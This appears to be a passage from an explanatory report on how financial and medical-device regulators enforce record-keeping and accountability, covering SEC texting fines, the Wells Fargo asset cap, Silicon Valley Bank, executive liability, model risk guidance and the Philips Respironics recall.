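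### Fines for missing text messages

SEC Rule 17a-4 lists the records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must preserve. Firms must keep core accounts such as ledgers for six years and communications about their business for three. From 1997, they had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, to prevent tampering. Since 2023, they have been able to keep an audit trail instead, which logs every change or deletion and lets an inspector recreate the original.

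Record-keeping rules don't help if the record exists only on an employee's own phone. The SEC found that firms' employees, including senior staff, routinely discussed business through texts and messaging apps on personal devices, according to a summary by the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that at many firms nearly everyone whose messages the SEC sampled had done this.

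The first large case came in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $200 million, $125 million of it to the SEC and the rest to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. In September 2022, sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion, and the CFTC fined eleven institutions another $710 million. ThinkAdvisor (2022) put the total, including JPMorgan's fine, at $2.01 billion. The table shows the SEC's share of the main settlements.

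| Date | Firms | SEC penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion | $69 million |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $26 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million | $5 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $393 million | $15 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million | $5 million |

By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms, and its penalties had passed $2 billion.

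The SEC pointed to harm to its own investigations, which, as JD Supra explains, had gone ahead without evidence the firms should have kept. It did not have to show that any customer had lost money or that the missing messages contained anything improper. This seems a sound basis for a penalty, because if the SEC had to prove what a missing message contained, the firms that kept the least would be the hardest to penalise. The SEC also charged firms with failing to supervise their staff, so a written ban on texting was no defence if nobody enforced it.

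The $1.1 billion in fines was arguably too much, because almost every large firm had the same problem and most of the messages were probably routine. The SEC later softened its approach. Three of the 26 firms in the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) paid less because they had reported themselves, and the next month an investment bank called Qatalyst Partners paid nothing for the same reason. The fall in average fines is weaker evidence of leniency, because the later groups included much smaller firms. Financial Advisor described the sixteen firms that settled in February 2024 as investment advisers and brokers.

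The last group settled a week before Mark Uyeda became the SEC's acting chairman. He was one of two commissioners who had urged the agency to rethink these cases. The SEC announced no further group settlements that year. Firms had meanwhile bought archiving software and tightened their rules on phones, but it is hard to know how much business still goes unrecorded, because firms cannot count messages they never captured.

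### From an examiner's finding to a formal order

The SEC found the missing messages by investigating firms across an industry. Examiners inspect large banks more continuously, visiting regularly or working on site all year. When they find a problem, they normally start with a mild response and escalate if the bank doesn't fix it, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The table shows the main steps in its current enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026).

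| Step | Usual trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too small for the next step | Advice, which the bank may decline |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive violation of banking law | The bank must correct the problem, and examiners check the repair |
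| Memorandum of understanding | Failure to correct such a practice in time | A written agreement, normally unpublished |
| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation, or a breach of an earlier order | A generally public order that a federal court can enforce; breaking it can bring fines |
| Receivership | Wilful violation of an order, very low capital, or other statutory grounds | The government takes over the bank |

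The OCC can skip steps, and it moves faster with large or complex banks. It may hold back if managers have a history of fixing the problems examiners find or have already started fixing the current ones. A bank short of capital can face a separate process, in which the OCC sets a higher minimum capital requirement for it and then enforces that requirement with a directive.

Most bank supervision happens in private, and the public generally learns of a problem only when regulators issue a formal order. Confidentiality encourages banks to be frank with examiners, but it also means that depositors and investors can't see how many warnings a bank has ignored.

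### Wells Fargo's seven years without growth

A formal order can also limit a bank's business. In 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts may have been unauthorised. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that the Fed also said the bank would have to replace three board members.

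The cap on growth cost Wells Fargo more each year, and the bank could end it only by repairing its controls, whereas a fine costs the same however slowly the offender reforms. The sums were also much larger. JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. Wells Fargo might not have matched that, but even a fraction of that growth would have been worth far more than the $185 million in penalties. A cap is easier to impose on an essential company than a shutdown, because existing customers can keep their accounts and loans. The Fed excluded certain emergency loans from the cap in 2020, when small businesses urgently needed to borrow during the pandemic.

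Before the Fed lifted the cap, an outside firm had to review the bank's improvements, and the Fed made its own assessment. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, and the bank's shares surged, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). The rest of the order stayed in force until the bank had also shown, with a second outside review, that its new programme was effective. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order in March 2026. Lifting the cap first let the bank grow again while the Fed kept some hold over it.

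Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of supervision, credited the repair to "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", in a statement quoted in regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap's effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Wells Fargo hired a new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, in 2019, and it once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, as American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* notes. The cap also did not work quickly. In December 2022, almost five years after the cap began, the bank agreed to pay $3.7 billion in fines and compensation over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, though some of that conduct predated the cap.

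### Silicon Valley Bank and the slow climb

Silicon Valley Bank failed while its examiners were still using their milder enforcement measures. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, as depositors were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more.

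The Fed published a critical review of its own supervision seven weeks later. Examiners had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen weaknesses in its risk management, including its liquidity, but did not appreciate how serious the problems were or make the bank fix them quickly enough. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding and had not finished it when the bank failed. They had also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

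Barr, who led the review, partly blamed a change in the culture of supervision. Staff had come to feel that they needed more evidence before acting, even when the weaknesses were clear and growing. Documenting a problem does not prevent a failure if the inspector then waits to act. The examiners already had a finding, a responsible bank and a range of penalties, but they had no deadline after which an unresolved finding had to be escalated or a senior official had to sign a reason for not escalating it.

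### The higher bar for findings in 2026

Since then, American regulators have asked examiners for more evidence before they act. In an April memo titled *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told the Fed examiners they oversee not to give excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk. To issue a binding finding on safety and soundness, examiners must normally determine that a deficiency creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused such harm. They must generally accept the bank's internal audit as proof that a problem is fixed, provided the auditors are competent, and may no longer keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) added guidance on further issues in September.

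The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put similar standards into a binding regulation in August. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Damage to the bank's reputation alone doesn't count. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said in an OCC release (2026) that financial risks and substantive violations of law should come ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

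In an appendix to its 2023 manual, the OCC (2023) warned large banks that persistent weaknesses could lead to growth restrictions or forced sales of businesses. The OCC (2026) deleted that appendix. The agency can still restrict a bank's growth where the law supports it, but its published policy no longer lists this as a consequence for banks that are slow to fix problems. The agency will also end an order once the bank reaches "substantial compliance", even if minor requirements remain unmet.

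Silicon Valley Bank's failure can support either side of the argument over whether examiners should concentrate on financial risk. Examiners issued many findings, often about governance and controls, while the bank's exposure to interest rates grew large enough to cause its failure. That can be read as a case for spending less time on paperwork and more on financial risk. But the review also found that examiners waited too long for proof, and the new standards require them to establish more before they can act.

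Wells Fargo is a harder case for the new approach. By September 2016 it had refunded only about $2.6 million in fees on the unauthorised accounts, a trivial sum for a bank that earned more than $20 billion a year. In the early years, an examiner would have struggled to show likely harm to the bank's finances. The new rule also lets examiners issue a matter requiring attention for a violation of banking law without showing financial harm, and opening accounts without consent was plainly illegal. But examiners would find it much harder to act on a gap in controls that hadn't yet led to a violation.

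Fed supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" findings to match the new principles, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, though findings were already falling for other reasons. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap the limits on bank examiners because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. State supervisors can keep their old standards.

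The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains that examiners can't escalate an observation merely because the bank did nothing about it, but they can use the underlying facts when they rate the bank's management. The firm advises banks to keep tracking observations and to record why they fixed each problem or accepted the risk, since a future administration may apply a different standard.

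### Making executives answer for the company

The new definition of an unsafe practice applies only to banks. Courts still judge individual officers and directors by an older test of whether their conduct created an abnormal risk of loss. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore concludes that the personal exposure of officers and directors did not shrink.

The best-known American law on executives' responsibility is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports and internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

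Prosecutors have rarely used these penalties. They first charged a chief executive with false certification in 2003, when they accused Richard Scrushy of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion at HealthSouth, a hospital company. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. It is difficult to prove what an executive knew, and prosecutors who can prove it can usually charge fraud anyway. The signing requirement probably has more effect inside the company, because a chief executive who has to sign will often ask subordinates to certify their own parts first.

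The same Act made it a crime to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. The offence covers investigations that have not yet begun, so shredding files before a subpoena arrives can still be a crime. Prosecutors have used it much more often than the certification offence, and against a wider range of people than Congress probably had in mind, including police officers who falsified reports. They also charged John Yates, a Florida fisherman who had ordered undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector measured them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 2015 because the law covers only objects used to record or preserve information.

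Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's branch network, is the only senior executive with a criminal conviction over the bank's accounts scandal. She pleaded guilty to the separate offence of obstructing a bank examination, by keeping information about the sales abuses from the OCC, and received three years' probation. The OCC also fined the former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life.

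Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to record in advance what each senior manager is responsible for, to help regulators prove who was responsible if something goes wrong. It began for banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must write a statement of that person's responsibilities and keep a map of how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

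Regulators have imposed few fines. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case closest to technology governance came in 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, which locked many of them out of their accounts. Abarca had not done enough to check that the bank's main technology supplier was ready for the move. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines.

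The regime probably has more effect than its fines suggest, although an £81,620 fine five years after the event looks like a weak deterrent. Managers who know they may have to show that they took reasonable steps have reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but this is weak evidence because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. In 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, which would keep the principle of individual responsibility but reduce the paperwork behind it.

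### Taking back executives' pay

Regulators can also try to recover pay that executives earned while the company was breaking the rules. Sarbanes-Oxley allows the SEC to recover a year's bonuses and share profits from the chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The SEC rarely used this power at first. Its first settlement with an individual came in 2007, when William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to return about $448 million in cash and share options over the backdating of options. Two years later the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins of CSK Auto without accusing him of personal wrongdoing, and he eventually returned $2.8 million.

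A newer rule, in force since December 2023, requires companies listed on American exchanges to have a policy for recovering bonuses that executives received over the previous three years because of an accounting error. It applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and it doesn't depend on the SEC choosing to act. Recoveries have been uncommon, partly because many corrections don't affect the figures that determined the bonus. The rule also covers only accounting errors, so if an executive skips an important control but the accounts remain accurate, the company has nothing to recover under it.

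Boards can go further if executives' contracts allow it. In 2017 Wells Fargo's directors took back $75 million from Stumpf and Tolstedt, on top of about $60 million the two had already forfeited. Barclays cut Staley's bonus by £500,000, nearly as much as his fine. Companies can do this without proving a crime, but directors have to be willing to act against their chief executive, and Wells Fargo's directors were already under intense public pressure.

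### Checking a bank's models

Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate how much they might lose in a crisis. In 2011 the Fed and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Fed's version, SR 11-7, became the standard reference. A bank was supposed to keep an inventory of its models and have people independent of the developers validate them. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, where it failed and what it assumed.

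Soon afterwards, in January 2012, JPMorgan adopted a new way of measuring the risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives, which roughly halved the reported risk. Staff ran the calculation by copying numbers between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank had the review process that the guidance described, but its reviewers approved the model, which the business wanted, despite knowing about some of the weaknesses in how it operated. The portfolio, known as the "London Whale" after the press's nickname for one of its traders, lost about $6.2 billion, though the faulty model was only one of the causes.

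The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. Banks had spent heavily on regular validation and documentation, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) cites complaints that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The table compares the two versions, using the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* for the current one.

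| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Review | At least once a year for each model | As often as the model's risk and use warrant |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with limits on any exception | Usual, with extra controls if an urgent need comes first |
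| Documentation | Enough for an unfamiliar reader to understand the model | "Adequate", to support continuity and track exceptions |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text keeps the most useful idea in the old one, "effective challenge". A reviewer needs the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to criticise it and enough standing to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers arguably lacked that standing. But the agencies now give more weight to how rigorous a review is than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This lets a small bank avoid creating a separate department, though it also makes it easier for a developer's close colleagues to count as independent.

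Guidance of this kind is not law. The agencies wrote in the 2026 text that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", which mostly repeats a position they had put into regulation in 2021. In a footnote, they kept the power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of models. The OCC used that kind of power in January 2013, when it issued a cease-and-desist order against JPMorgan that cited inadequate model risk management among other failures. The definition of an unsafe practice has changed more than the status of guidance. A bank with no model inventory would now probably be safe from an order unless the OCC could show that material financial harm was likely.

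The guidance still applies to older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their general risk management for these systems, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask the public for information about them. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

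In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for those questions. It has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing, documentation and internal audit. Examiners can classify an AI system more by the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has given it than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve closer attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos.

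The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. An examiner can use it to ask a bank who approved an AI agent and what tests the agent passed. If the bank has no record of either, the examiner can offer an observation, which the bank is free to decline, or try to show that the missing controls broke a law or could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm.

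## How do medical device regulators enforce rules and record-keeping?

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors have an easier task than bank examiners because a missing record at a medical device factory is usually a legal violation in itself. A court can then stop production, and prosecutors can charge an executive who knew nothing about the failure. Even so, the court order against Philips came more than eight years after the first known complaints about crumbling foam in its breathing machines.

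### A working device can be illegal

The U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* classifies any device as adulterated if its maker did not follow the FDA's quality rules. The same label applies to a product that contains a "filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance".

Suppose a company makes 1,000 infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, and its procedures require workers to test the alarm on each one and record the result. If nobody recorded the test for 200 of them, those 200 are legally adulterated and illegal to sell, even if every alarm works. The FDA doesn't need to find a faulty pump or an injured patient to prove a violation.

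The rule makes sense because checking finished products can't replace controls on how a company makes them. Some tests destroy the device, some defects appear only after years of use, and a hospital can't tell by looking at a pump whether anyone tested it. But the rule would be absurd to enforce to the letter, since almost every factory has a missing signature somewhere, so a lot depends on how the FDA uses its discretion.

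### The files an inspector asks for

A quality system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that a company uses to design, make and monitor its products. The FDA has required one since 1978 and added controls on design in 1997, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The current regulation took effect on February 2, 2026, and adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers.

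Manufacturers write many of the detailed rules themselves. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the previous regulation as a "mandatory and flexible framework", under which each manufacturer develops procedures suited to its device and must follow them. This resembles California's approach to frontier safety frameworks, except that an FDA inspector can also object that a procedure is inadequate.

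| File | What it contains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development file | Requirements, reviews, risk analysis, test results and later changes | Whether the company tested the design it sells |
| Medical device file | Specifications, labels, and instructions for making and checking the device | What workers should have done |
| Batch record | The manufacturing and test history of each batch or unit | What they did |
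| Complaint file | Each complaint and its investigation, or the reason for not investigating | When the company learned of a problem |
| Corrective and preventive action file | The cause, the remedy and a check that the remedy worked | What the company did about it |

American manufacturers have long used other names for some of these records, such as "design history file". The consultancy Maven expects the ISO terms to replace those names.

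Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) links a company's records of complaints, investigations and fixes. If three hospitals complain that a pump's alarm is too quiet, the company should log the complaints, look for the cause and check whether other models use the same speaker. It then has to fix the problem and verify that the fix worked before closing the file. Even makers of simple devices that are exempt from most of the quality rules must keep complaint files.

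Under ISO 13485, a company must keep records for at least the lifetime of the device, as the company defines it, and for at least two years after release. If a company expects a ventilator to last ten years, it must keep the ventilator's records for at least ten years. The EU's fixed ten-year period for AI documentation is simpler, but the device rule better matches how long a product can hurt someone.

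Inspectors have broad access to these files. The U.S. Code extends device inspections to "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bear on whether a product is adulterated. Refusing to let an inspector see or copy a required record is itself an offence, according to an older copy of the statute on the FDA's website.

### Whether inspectors should read internal audits

Until 2026, FDA inspectors could not normally read the reports of companies' mandatory internal quality audits or of senior managers' reviews of the results. They could only ask a manager to certify in writing that the audits and reviews had taken place. Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, a page by a seller of compliance services, explains that the FDA wanted companies to criticise themselves candidly without fearing a citation.

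The new regulation ended this protection for internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) argues that manufacturers already have to give these documents to other regulators, so showing them to American inspectors is no extra burden. That answers the complaint about cost, but only partly answers the one about candour, because a company that sells only in the United States may not already write its audits with a regulator in mind.

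Early signs suggest that companies will word their audits differently. At a conference in May 2026, Jaimi Gaffe, a lawyer at Johnson & Johnson, said her company was being "more careful" with the language of its audits so that they presented the context accurately (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). This could reduce exaggeration, but it could also lead auditors to describe a failure, such as untested alarms, as an "opportunity for improvement". Another lawyer on the panel thought it was too early to know.

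According to FDA Law Blog's *Another QMSR Town Hall* (2026), the FDA will specifically request audit reports in baseline inspections and in inspections before it approves a device, but it does not plan to read every audit. In other inspections, it expects to decide what to request based on what it finds. For example, an inspector who finds a design problem might look at how the company's auditors had assessed design.

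On balance, ending the exception for audit reports seems right. It never covered CAPA files, so inspectors could already see when a company had fixed a problem found in an audit. The exception mainly helped companies that found a problem and did nothing. The weakest part of the change is that inspectors can also read reports from before February 2026, whose writers had good reason to think no inspector would see them. The FDA could protect some candour by counting an audit in the company's favour when it led to a prompt repair.

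The FDA also declined to accept private ISO 13485 certificates in place of its own inspections, because it neither supervises the auditors who issue them nor evaluates the auditors' reports. It does accept some audits from an international programme in which regulators authorise and oversee the auditors.

### From an observation to an injunction

An FDA inspector who finds apparent violations lists them on Form 483, which the company receives at the end of the visit. These are the inspector's observations, not a final decision by the agency. The company normally has 15 business days to respond if it wants the FDA to consider its answer before deciding what to do next.

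If the problems are serious, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it publishes. A letter carries no fine, but customers and investors can read it. Until the company corrects the violations, the agency can also refuse to approve new high-risk devices related to them.

The FDA needs the Justice Department and a court for most of its stronger enforcement measures. In a seizure, a judge orders US marshals to seize the devices, which removes a batch from the market but leaves the factory running. An injunction can stop production until the company fixes its quality system. Many companies agree to a consent decree, which is an injunction negotiated with the government, and a company that violates one can be held in contempt of court. The FDA can order a recall itself if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

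The last step is a criminal charge. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent. A repeat offence, or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead, is a felony with a maximum of three years.

### The president and the rats

A senior executive who took no part in the violation can still be convicted of the misdemeanour. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March 1972, they found that conditions had improved but still saw signs of rodents. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

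The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors must show that an executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the executive failed to do so. They don't have to show that the executive knew about it. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. The case is often cited for liability without knowledge, although Park had known of the problem from the FDA's letters.

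The Park doctrine avoids the difficulty prosecutors face under Sarbanes-Oxley, where they must prove what an executive knew when signing the accounts. It also gives executives a reason to make sure that bad news reaches them, because ignorance won't protect them. But it can make someone a criminal for another person's mistake, which is a fair reason to use it sparingly. Britain's regime for senior bankers is easier to defend on that ground because it asks whether a manager took reasonable steps.

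Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, but the sentences can be much heavier than Park's. In 2011, four executives of the device maker Synthes received five to nine months in prison after pleading guilty as responsible officers. The company had arranged for surgeons to try a bone cement in spinal operations without the FDA's permission, and three patients died.

### Philips Respironics

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea by pushing air into a sleeping patient's throat. It lined some of these devices with polyurethane foam to make them quieter. The foam could crumble into the air the patient breathed and release harmful chemicals.

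The table draws mainly on the 28-page list of inspection observations by the FDA (2021).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Philips receives complaints about degraded foam in its Trilogy ventilators and emails its foam supplier |
| August 2016 | The supplier confirms the problem, and a laboratory finds that this type of foam resists heat and humidity badly |
| April 12, 2018 | Philips opens a preliminary CAPA file, covering only the Trilogy ventilators |
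| June 20, 2018 | It closes the file without starting a formal CAPA |
| June 19, 2019 | It opens a CAPA that also covers sleep apnoea machines |
| December 2020 | An internal assessment finds a "significant biological risk" to patients |
| June 14, 2021 | Philips announces a recall, which eventually covers about 15 million devices |
| August 26 to November 9, 2021 | The FDA inspects the factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania |
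| April 4, 2024 | The Justice Department files its complaint |
| April 9, 2024 | A federal court enters the consent decree |

The inspector found at least 14 tests and assessments, dated between April 2016 and January 2021, that had alerted Philips to possible problems with foam or chemical emissions. In the inspector's view, none had led to an adequate risk analysis in time. In June 2018, Philips rated harm from the foam as unlikely, although the instructions on its form reserved that rating for isolated incidents and the company knew of 17 cases. That August, an internal email confirmed that the foam broke down in hot, humid conditions and recorded a decision to keep using it in the Trilogy.

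The inspector searched Philips's complaints since 2008 for words such as "particles", "airway" and "black", and found more than 222,000 matches. Citeline's *‘A Very Broad Search’* (2021) reported that the company's chief executive rejected the claim that it had failed to investigate hundreds of thousands of complaints about the recalled machines. His objection was reasonable, because a complaint about a black power cable would also match. Philips itself counted 1,254 complaints with a confirmed link to foam between 2014 and April 2021. But 110 of these had arrived by the end of 2017, which was surely enough to justify a formal investigation.

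Almost all of this evidence came from Philips's own files. The records were very good evidence but gave little warning, since the inspector assembled them only after the recall. A rule requiring senior approval to close a safety file might not have helped, because Philips already had a review board that decided which preliminary files became formal corrective and preventive actions (CAPAs), and this file never became one.

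Enforcement was slow even after the inspection. Philips began discussing a consent decree with the government in July 2022, and the court entered it 29 months after the inspection ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics from Manufacturing and Distributing Adulterated and Misbranded Sleep* lists two earlier FDA warning letters about the Murrysville factory, another to a subsidiary in California and a previous consent decree with a sister company.

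The decree stopped Philips from making or distributing most sleep and respiratory devices at three Pennsylvania sites. Before resuming, Philips must hire outside experts, complete a plan to repair, replace or refund the recalled machines, and receive written notice from the FDA that it appears to comply. The court made an exception for devices that patients medically need, much as the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo keep serving customers under the cap. The decree also names individual executives, including the parent company's chief executive, Roy Jakobs. The defendants settled without a finding of liability.

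Court-ordered device repairs also need to be checked. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal court, Philips Respironics enter consent decree* notes that Philips had to pull more than 13,000 reworked machines from the market in early 2023. The consent decree therefore requires an independent expert to evaluate the company's tests of its replacement foam.

Most of the known cost to Philips has come from patients and investors. The company paid €1,025 million in early 2025 to settle American claims for injuries and medical monitoring, according to Philips (2025). Reuters' *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall* (2026) reported that its shares lost about two-thirds of their value after the recall, but that a Dutch court refused shareholders' request for an inquiry into its management. In November 2026 Philips announced an agreement in principle to settle the Justice Department's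 criminal and civil investigations. Lecourrier.vn's *Philips annonce un accord "de principe" concernant le rappel d'appareils de sommeil* (2026) reports that Philips set aside €288 million, about six days of revenue, and expects to settle in early 2027.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Device makers also have to report failures while their products are in use. The table compares the main deadlines for manufacturers.

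| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if it was unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again | 30 days | 15 days |
| Urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |

These are maximums, and EU law generally expects a manufacturer to report sooner if it can. American hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries from devices within ten working days.

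Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions even if no one is harmed, whereas most of California's SB 53 does not cover near misses. For example, a manufacturer may have to report that an infusion pump stopped during a test with no patient connected. In the United States, the 30-day reporting period starts when any employee learns of the event, so a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping the news from its managers. A device can be "misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell, if its manufacturer fails to file a required report. The US government made a similar allegation against Philips, saying it had not told the FDA about corrections to its devices.

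### Approving changes to an AI model in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device that rarely changes, such as a metal hip, better than an AI model that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application.

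The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another

The plan for a hypothetical program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow the developer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 94% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The developer can release a retrained version under the plan only if it meets both conditions, and then records the data, the results and the approval in its quality system.

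Teaching the program to detect tumours would be a different change, so the developer would need to apply again. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan without permission is selling an adulterated and misbranded device. Changing the plan to fit the new model would usually need the FDA's approval too.

The approach works best when a developer can predict what it will change and how to test it. This is realistic for a program with one medical task but harder for a general-purpose model that might gain unexpected abilities during training. Even for a narrow program, a fixed set of test images becomes less useful over time because hospitals buy new scanners and developers learn which images the program gets wrong. The FDA will also often have to rely on the company's records, since it doesn't review each update before it reaches patients.

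### Europe's private inspectors

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. National authorities designate and supervise them. A manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device pays a notified body to assess its quality system and technical documentation, and can't legally sell the device without a certificate. The notified body must check the manufacturer again at least once a year, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. National governments set the fines, so they vary between countries.

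European manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after selling the last device of a model, or fifteen for implants. They must also have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, and they may not penalise that person for doing the job properly.

The yearly visits are an advantage over the FDA's less regular inspections, but letting the company choose and pay its inspector is an obvious weakness. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, used cheap industrial silicone in breast implants for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but the minimum is only one every five years.

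### What regulators don't see

The reliability of incident reports depends on the companies that file them. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the breakdown of foam in its devices, none of which mentioned an injury or death. From then until September 2023, the agency received more than 116,000 reports from manufacturers, patients and others, 561 of which mentioned a death. A report doesn't prove that the foam caused the harm, and publicity about the recall encouraged people to file them. But by April 2021 Philips had itself confirmed far more than 30 complaints about foam.

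Late reporting is common too. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% took more than six months.

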